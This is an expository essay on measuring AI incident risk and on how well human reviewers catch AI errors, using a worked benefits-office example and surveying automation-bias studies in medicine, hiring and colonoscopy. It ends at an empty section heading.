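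Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (ICML 2026) why incident counts alone can't measure risk. A count may rise because systems have become more harmful, more people use them, reports have caught up with earlier events, or journalists have become more interested.

Researchers tested this problem on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report incidents to its Department of Motor Vehicles. They divided the history of a type of incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak, and tried to identify those phases from the AI Incident Database alone. Agreement with the mandatory reports was close to chance (kappa = 0.062). Experts who read the same data recovered some of the changes that the statistics missed. The test concerned changes over time and didn't compare lifecycle stages, but it gives little reason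 to trust a ranking of stages based on similar voluntary data.

Counting incidents also gives each one equal weight. A wrong label that affects thousands of patients and a single embarrassing chatbot reply may each be one entry. Ranking the stages by risk requires knowing how often each produces errors, how much harm those errors do, and how many get past any checks.

### A ranking for the benefits office

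A simple measure combines these three things:

risk = frequency × severity × chance of escaping review

Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office catch 300 of the 350 errors that come from the model or from using the score outside its purpose. They catch none of the 150 that come from wrong records, because they see only those records. If they catch model errors and misapplied scores at the same rate, the result is:

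| Source of the error | Errors a month | Chance of escaping review | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| Model | 250 | 14% | about 36 |
| Score used outside its purpose | 100 | 14% | about 14 |
| Total | 500 | 40% | 200 |

Wrong records cause 150 of the 200 wrong decisions and the model causes at most 50, even though the model causes half of the wrong recommendations.

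This affects where the office should spend its money. Halving the model's errors would prevent 125 wrong recommendations a month but only about 18 wrong decisions, because caseworkers would have corrected the rest. Halving the number of wrong records would prevent 75 wrong decisions. Improving the model would also save caseworkers about 107 corrections, which may be worthwhile. The supplier could truthfully claim to have removed a quarter of all errors, but most claimants would notice no difference.

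The office could also change the last part of the formula by showing caseworkers payslips, which would let them catch some of the wrong records. They would have to catch more than 76 percent of those records for wrong records to cause fewer wrong decisions than the model does.

So far every error has counted equally. With the escape rates in the table, the model becomes the biggest risk if its errors are on average more than 4.2 times as harmful as those from wrong records. Using the score outside its purpose becomes a bigger risk than wrong records if its errors are more than 10.5 times as harmful.

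Whether that is realistic depends partly on who estimates the harm. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every wrong record leads to a wrong payment and every other error leads to a wrong refusal. The finance director and the welfare adviser both count a wrong payment as a loss of 600. The director puts a wrong refusal at 200, and the adviser puts it at 5,400. Their monthly totals are:

| Source of the error | Finance director | Welfare adviser |
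|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Model | about 7,100 | about 193,000 |
| Score used outside its purpose | about 2,900 | about 77,000 |

The director would tell the office to check its records, while the adviser would start with the model, although they agree on how many errors each source produces and how many the caseworkers miss. Anyone who calls a stage the riskiest therefore needs to say whose losses they are counting.

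Averages may also hide severe harm to a few people. If the same wrong record leads to a refusal six months in a row, one claimant could lose half a year's income while the office counts six separate errors. The formula can include this harm only if somebody notices that the errors affected the same person.

### The case for each stage

The best argument for treating input as the riskiest stage is that input errors can look correct to everyone at later stages, as the mistyped income did. This argument is strongest when the reviewer has no independent evidence, and it would be much weaker if caseworkers routinely spoke to claimants.

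The best argument that processing carries the most risk is that one supplier's faults can affect many offices. Suppose the supplier sells the same model to 40 similar offices. If about 36 model errors a month get through in each office, the total is roughly 1,400, and all of them may come from a few faults that only the supplier can repair. The offices' wrong records cause more wrong decisions in total, but those come from thousands of unrelated mistakes. A regulator with time to investigate only one organisation might therefore choose the supplier, even though each office would be right to start with its own records.

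One can argue that the output and its use carry the most risk, because a wrong score does little harm until somebody acts on it. Managers can often change a threshold or stop using a score for renewals within a day, whereas retraining a model or cleaning up years of records could take months. This is a good reason to look at decisions first when harm is already happening, but a weaker reason to call them the main source of risk, since a careful policy for using scores will still produce bad decisions if the scores are wrong.

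For an office like this one, where reviewers see only the data the system used, wrong records are probably the best place to start unless the other errors are several times as harmful. But the office would have trouble discovering this from its own files, because its log of corrections would contain 300 entries a month, all for errors from the model or from misapplied scores. To find the wrong records, someone would have to check a sample of decisions that caseworkers had approved against payslips or bank statements.

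## What human review at the end assumes

The caseworkers in the benefits office correct 300 of the 500 wrong recommendations each month. Engineers and lawyers would call them "humans in the loop", a phrase that covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase can mean an annotator who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

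### Three kinds of human involvement

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts these jobs by how much a person's answer can change the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the system finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the system does its work, then a person makes a single choice that becomes the result. In an involved interaction, the system and the person pass the work back and forth, with no preset limit.

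Their example is a route planner. If it offers one route to accept or reject, the driver is only monitoring. If it offers the fastest route, the most economical one and one that passes petrol stations, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling", answer questions about dates and luggage, and get advice to take the train.

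The comparison comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate. An oracle machine is an imaginary program that can query an outside source, the oracle, and use the answers. Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as the oracle. In trivial monitoring, the program reaches the same result whatever the person answers, unless the person stops it. An endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program sends one query and returns the answer. An involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can send any number of queries, each of which can depend on earlier answers.

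The same oracle can help solve more problems through Turing reductions than through many-one reductions. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that a system gets the most from a person by consulting them repeatedly, which also gives the person more chances to notice a problem early. For example, the benefits software might prompt the caseworker to check why a claimant's income has more than doubled since last year, and the caseworker might discover that someone typed 3,100 instead of 1,300.

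Human reviewers can get tired and change their answers, unlike a mathematical oracle. In the theory, twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are nearly equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options (about a million). Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that no person could use such a list. Each extra question also adds a chance of error, so a caseworker who gets each question right 98 percent of the time will get all twenty right only about 67 percent of the time.

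The three categories also leave out what happens if the person does nothing, which Baum and Laux consider the main distinction. A caseworker is a gate if no claim can go through without their signature, and a switch if every recommendation takes effect after two days unless they object. If the caseworker is off sick, a gate delays decisions, while a switch lets them take effect unreviewed. Chiodo and colleagues class both the take-it-or-leave-it route planner and a self-driving car with a safety driver as trivial monitoring, even though the driver has to accept the planner's route before following it, while the self-driving car keeps going unless somebody intervenes.

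A required approval step can still be a formality, because a reviewer who has to click "approve" on every case may do so without thinking. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines that treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it.

### Five kinds of failure

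Chiodo and colleagues divide the failures of human involvement into five categories:

- **The AI components:** for example, the system receives input that its developers didn't expect.
- **The process and workflow:** the person has too little time, power or support.
- **The interface:** the display is confusing or incomplete, or nobody has trained the person to use it.
- **The person:** fatigue, stress, automation bias or a lack of courage gets in the way.
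- **Outside circumstances:** laws or public expectations are unreasonable.

They apply the list to the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, where the alarm system used no AI but relied on a human check. The system sent an employee the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee, who was working alone on the third day of the job, had to phone a guard to climb to the attic and look, but the guard climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then tried to reach a manager, and more than 30 minutes passed between the alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

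Chiodo and colleagues find fault with the message, the training, the six-minute climb, the employee's lack of courage, and the French practice of never connecting fire alarms directly to the fire brigade. Some of these faults could be classified differently. For example, if the employee had no authority to call the fire brigade, phoning the manager first was a workflow fault and had little to do with courage. The list is useful for finding things to repair, but it can't establish who was to blame.

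### Does more interaction make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the most useful kind of human involvement also makes responsibility hardest to assign, and they call this trade-off unavoidable. In an involved interaction, the person's answers change what the system does next, and the system's questions change how the person sees the case. Even with a complete log, they say, it may be impossible to work out how the person's answers affected the result. Responsibility for an endpoint action is much simpler to assign because one person made a single choice.

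A process that nobody could have predicted can sometimes still be explained afterwards, though part of Chiodo and colleagues' argument treats prediction and explanation as the same thing. Nobody can predict a chess game from its first move, but a player with the record can replay it and look for the losing move. The programs in their model are deterministic, so an investigator could rerun the log with one answer changed. But a different early answer may lead to questions that nobody asked the caseworker at the time, and the investigator can only guess at the replies. The first answer in an exchange may therefore be very hard to test, although the last is easy. Chiodo and colleagues are right to that extent, and the poor results of fault-finding models on long logs support them.

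*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for moral responsibility. A person needs causal power (they can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation) and self-control (they can choose an action and carry it out). A caseworker who works through a claim with the system will usually have more power and knowledge than one who sees only a finished score. On this account, more interaction makes the caseworker more responsible, even if nobody can separate their contribution from the system's.

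People seem to judge their own involvement in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

A person's minimal involvement can make it too easy to hold them responsible. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and might have seen the pedestrian sooner by watching the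 road. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver faced all the criminal liability, although Uber had failed to act on safety flaws. They think courts should be wary of such results.

So the trade-off applies to tracing how one answer affected the result, but probably not to responsibility in general. Courts can also divide liability without tracing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure at that firm.

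### When review reduces errors

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right ones that the reviewer wrongly changes. In a yes-or-no decision, changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. After review, the share of wrong decisions is:

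p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if:

pd > (1 − p)f

The caseworkers' detection rate is 60 percent, which leaves 200 errors uncorrected. But that figure ignores the right recommendations they change by mistake. Suppose they do this 2 percent of the time, and the supplier then improves the model so that it is wrong on only 1 percent of claims:

| | AI wrong on 5% of claims | AI wrong on 1% of claims |
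|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the caseworkers miss | 200 | 40 |
| Right recommendations they spoil | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 390 | 238 |

With the better model, the same caseworkers, working in the same way, more than double the number of errors. Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when p equals f/(d + f), about 3.2 percent here. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases.

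Review can be worthwhile even if it adds more errors than it removes, provided that the ones it removes are much worse. Suppose that, with the better model, all 60 corrections reverse wrong refusals and all 198 mistaken changes lead to wrong payments. By the welfare adviser's estimates, review would prevent 324,000 in harm and cause 118,800. By the finance director's estimates, it would prevent only 12,000 and still cause 118,800.

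The error rate at which review makes sense also has an upper limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. So the error rate has to be high enough for review to help, but low enough to justify using the system. The range widens considerably if reviewers wrongly change fewer correct decisions. With a false override rate of 0.1 percent, review would help at any error rate above about 0.17 percent.

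The checklist suggests tracking both the error detection rate and how often people override the system. The override rate means little alone because it doesn't show how many of the overrides were right. With the old model, the caseworkers change 490 recommendations a month, and about 61 percent of those changes are right. With the new model, they change 258 a month, and only about 23 percent are right.

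### What a reviewer needs

The formula takes d and f as given, but in practice they depend on the reviewer's situation. Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if they meet the three conditions for moral responsibility and also have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks. The assumptions behind final review match these conditions roughly as follows:

| Assumption | Condition |
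|---|---|
| The error shows in the output | Epistemic access |
| Checking is easier than producing | Epistemic access |
| The reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's | Epistemic access |
| Attention lasts when errors are rare | Self-control |
| There is enough time | Epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power |
| The reviewer may and will say no | Causal power and fitting intentions |
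| The output can still be stopped | Causal power |

Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the circumstances, not perfect knowledge. How much is enough depends partly on the system. The same caseworker knows enough to improve a model that is wrong on 5 percent of claims but not one that is wrong on 1 percent.

### Seeing the error

A mistyped income produces a recommendation that looks right. Because 150 of the 500 errors are of this kind, the caseworkers can't catch more than 70 percent of the errors, however carefully they read the file. The law may not help much. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to do, including understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that the list doesn't mention the system's input.

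An office can make some of these errors visible. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. This alert would catch the 3,100 if the office had a second figure to compare it with.

Other errors are visible only across many decisions. A caseworker can't tell from one refusal that the model gets 12 percent of self-employed people's claims wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody studies many results and can have the system redesigned or retrained. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

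Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. If the system bases a refusal on a payslip on page eleven, the caseworker can open that page. But organisations often automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the staff to check the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because operators can't verify in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

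Chiodo and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to have the reviewer abort the task rather than correct the output. The reviewer then only has to recognise an error, and doesn't have to be as capable as the system. Aborting helps less with yes-or-no decisions, because anyone who knows that "refuse" is wrong also knows that the answer is "pay". It helps more if the caseworker can set aside a doubtful claim and ask for evidence, although the claimant then has to wait for the money.

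Even a capable reviewer adds little if they make the same mistakes as the system. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that support it. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement without the system. In one of their examples, an intensive-care doctor has used a warning system for so long that it has shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. This influence remains even when the doctor overrides the system.

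Reviewers can also influence the model. If the benefits model learned from the caseworkers' wrong refusals, the model and the caseworkers will probably make the same mistake on the next similar claim.

One remedy is to have caseworkers decide each claim before they see the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case first partly counters the influence of the output, although people like the system less when they have to do this. Caseworkers would also have to do the full work on every claim, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. The EDPS checklist suggests the less demanding option of testing caseworkers' decisions without the system from time to time. Neither method helps with a prejudice that the model learned from the caseworkers.

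### Attention and time

If the office has three caseworkers and 20 working days a month, each reviews about 167 claims a day. About eight of the old model's recommendations on those claims are wrong, compared with fewer than two of the new model's. Sterz and colleagues say that people who use a reliable system can rationally turn their attention to other tasks, and that anyone's mind will wander if the job is dull enough. If so, the detection rate will fall as the model improves, and the estimate of 238 errors is too low.

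An office can plant known errors among the claims, which gives caseworkers something to find and shows how many they catch. The EDPS checklist recommends regular exercises of this kind when they can't harm anyone. However, the results apply only to the kinds of error the office thought to plant. Caseworkers might find 90 percent of the misapplied rules in an exercise and still miss all 150 wrong records in real claims.

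Frequent false alarms can also wear people down. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, past AI scanners and then a manual check. Early suspicion fell on the staff who did the manual check. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and may have lost faith in a scanner that mostly flagged harmless people.

The three caseworkers have 420 hours a month between them, or about two and a half minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. That may be enough to read a summary, but a ten-minute phone call about every claimant's income would take nearly 1,670 hours, the work of twelve people. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift. A limit protects the quality of each review, but unless the office hires more staff, the remaining claims have to wait or go through unreviewed.

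Reviewing fewer claims would give the caseworkers more time for each one. If the system recommends 2,000 refusals a month and they review only those, they have more than twelve minutes per claim, enough to ask about income. Wrong payments would then go through unchecked, which the welfare adviser would probably accept more readily than the finance director would.

The office could also let the system select which claims need a person. In a method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set contains one answer, that answer takes effect automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. Researchers have found that the method improves accuracy on certain tasks. But nobody would review the claim with the mistyped income, because its set would contain only "refuse".

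### Saying no in time

A caseworker who spots an error must also be able and willing to act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the program, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

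In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. EDPS reports that performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without a proper review.

Rules meant to make reviewers accountable can also discourage them from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but that those who must file a report after each override may leave some wrong outputs uncorrected. The office could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing isn't always easier. The EDPS checklist goes further and includes a formal right to halt the whole system without reprisal.

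Such measures protect caseworkers who want to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions from reviewing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Reviewers also have to object in time, which for Baum and Laux means before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Caseworkers who review recommendations on Friday can prevent a wrong refusal if the office holds the recommendations until then. If refusals take effect at once, the caseworkers can only reverse them, and a claimant may already have missed the rent. Similarly, the EDPS notes that police may arrest someone a system has identified and release them only after a person has assessed the case. AI agents make this problem more common because they can act before anyone checks.

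Holding the output until someone has checked it can also cause harm, as it did at Notre-Dame, where the fire spread while people verified the alarm. The benefits office could limit this harm by paying claimants provisionally until a caseworker has confirmed a refusal, but it wouldn't be able to recover some of that money.

### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. If two caseworkers each missed 40 percent of errors independently, only 16 percent, or 80 of the 500, would get past both. But the first caseworker's 200 misses include all 150 errors that come from wrong records and only 50 of the other 350. A second caseworker who reads the same file will also miss the 150 and will catch six in seven of the 50. About 157 errors remain, nearly twice the 80 expected.

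The second caseworker will also change some correct recommendations. Suppose that either caseworker can change a recommendation, and that each wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct ones, independently of the other. Together they wrongly change about 376, which brings the total to about 533 errors, more than the 390 with one caseworker or the 500 with no review.

The office would do better to change a recommendation only when both caseworkers agree. This would leave about 243 errors uncorrected and introduce only about 4 new ones, for a total of roughly 247. The second caseworker could get the same result by checking only the 490 claims, out of 10,000, that the first wanted to change. At two and a half minutes each, this would take about 20 hours a month.

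This figure still depends on the two caseworkers making their mistaken changes independently. If a confusing payslip misleads one of them, it may well mislead the other. One item on the checklist is for organisations to record how often their reviewers agree, but reviewers may agree often because they are right or because the same bad files misled them. To catch the 150 wrong records, the office should give one caseworker better evidence before it pays a second one to read the same file.

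## How well reviewers catch errors in practice

The benefits office example uses invented rates, with caseworkers catching 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changing 2 percent of the right ones. Real rates are hard to measure because researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant errors or use questions with known answers. Studies of people doing their ordinary work are more realistic but rarely have an answer key, so they tend to measure something else, such as how often reviewers approve outputs.

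Experiments also define success differently. Their results are easier to compare if "detection" means that a person reached the right answer when the AI's output was wrong, and "false override" means that they reached a wrong answer when the output was right.

### Cockpits, rare targets and mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both tendencies with students doing a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges in front of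 them showed that it was wrong.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools on screens cluttered with other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30 percent when only one screen in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that people who rarely see a target become more willing to answer "no", which also reduces their false alarms. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced the misses. These results are some of the best evidence for planting test errors among real cases, although they come from a laboratory search task.

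Professional expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

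| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Final errors per 100 mammograms, 30 of them with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

The last column combines the other two. Only the very experienced radiologists ended up with fewer errors than the suggestions contained, and only just.

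In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A trial can therefore show that AI helps doctors even when the doctors make the AI's answers worse. Chiodo and colleagues cite similar research by Sele and Chugunova, which suggests that putting a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce accuracy.

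### Doctors and faulty advice from language models

A language model can mislead even doctors who have been trained in how such models go wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

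Physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases. Those who received three sound recommendations and three faulty ones did so in 76.1 percent, and the gap after statistical adjustment was 18.3 percentage points. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound recommendations, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the cases with faulty ones.

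Some physicians probably never looked at the faulty recommendation, so the detection rate among those who did may have been lower. Even so, 62 percent is fairly good for a review. With recommendations that were wrong half the time, the physicians would have reduced errors by about half. But no hospital would use a system that is wrong that often, and physicians with sound advice still got nearly 10 percent of cases wrong. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 13 percent of cases. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

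A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians. They assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

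The traffic light is a second automatic check, and the physicians may simply have followed it. It probably works better on planted errors than on natural ones. When researchers insert a mistake into one model's answer, other models may still get the case right, so their answers differ from the altered one. A case misleading enough to cause a natural error in ChatGPT may cause the same error in the other models, and the light would then be green.

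### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a system made itself, rather than planted ones. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them. The physicians saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than alone.

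Rearranging the published counts shows how the same physicians did as reviewers of CORA:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 34 percent of CORA's errors and overrode 10 percent of its correct answers. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128. In 61 of the 67 cases where a physician overrode a correct answer, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's.

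Whether the physicians caught an error depended on what they already knew. In 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer had been right, and the physician kept it in 31 of them. In the other 44, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and no physician reached the right one after seeing CORA's answer and its sources.

Citations made a large difference in the 48 cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Citations helped when CORA was right and the physician was wrong. Physicians then adopted CORA's answer 77 percent of the time if they saw support for it in the citations and 34 percent if they didn't.

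Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder, and the numbers are small. The finding is still worrying because these physicians read the sources, as careful reviewers should, and most of them abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

### Do explanations, delay or experience help?

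Showing reviewers why a system reached its answer has not reliably helped them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

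Another idea is to delay the advice until the doctor has formed an opinion. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues also had every physician answer before seeing CORA's answer, and the physicians still changed 17 of 48 right answers to wrong ones. Delaying the advice at least leaves a record of the reviewer's independent opinion, so others can see when the advice changed their mind.

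The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Less experienced reviewers may therefore benefit most from good advice but also be harmed most by bad advice. An organisation that replaces its specialists with juniors and an AI system would be relying on the weaker group of reviewers.

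When a system is very accurate, catching its errors may matter less than accepting its right answers. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the model's prediction was wrong in only 120. The pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327 readings and changed a wrong one to a right one in 477. In the remaining 460, they apparently ended up with a wrong diagnosis. The model was wrong in at most 120 of these, so it had displayed the right diagnosis in at least 340. Catching every model error could therefore have prevented at most 120 wrong diagnoses.

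### Recruiters and lenders given discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people correct discriminatory advice. The researchers, most of whom worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

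The applicants were real people who had earlier either added numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

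Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Professionals who worked without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove the professionals' bias about nationality. Some of this bias was their own, since Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

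This happened even though the professionals often went against the AI's grades. Even when the AI's overall grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from machines. But the generic AI pushed every choice in the same direction, so even a weak influence added up over the group's roughly 5,700 choices. A manager who saw frequent overrides might have mistakenly concluded that review was working.

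The experiment also gave participants a reason to accept the discriminatory advice, because most would have earned significantly more by following either AI closely than by making their own choices. The incentive might be even stronger in a real company. The thirteen participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, which the experiment had not given them.

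HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington study in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but their names and affiliations suggested different races. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the simulated AI recommendations they were given. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

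### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Regular use of AI could also make people worse at finding errors on their own. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the software was active only on some days, the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

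Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations. Before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 percent (145 of 648), about a fifth lower.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the figure, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the groups may explain part of it. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many they find. Neither the average number of adenomas per patient nor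 the number of advanced ones changed significantly.

Three months seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks, and searched less actively on days without them. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software. If the cause is habit, the effect might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, takes that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time, so the question remains open.

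Patients may still benefit while the software is on. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent without it, though her own hospital's trial found no significant difference. A decline in unaided skill would matter most for growths the software fails to mark and when it isn't working.

### Code review at twice the load

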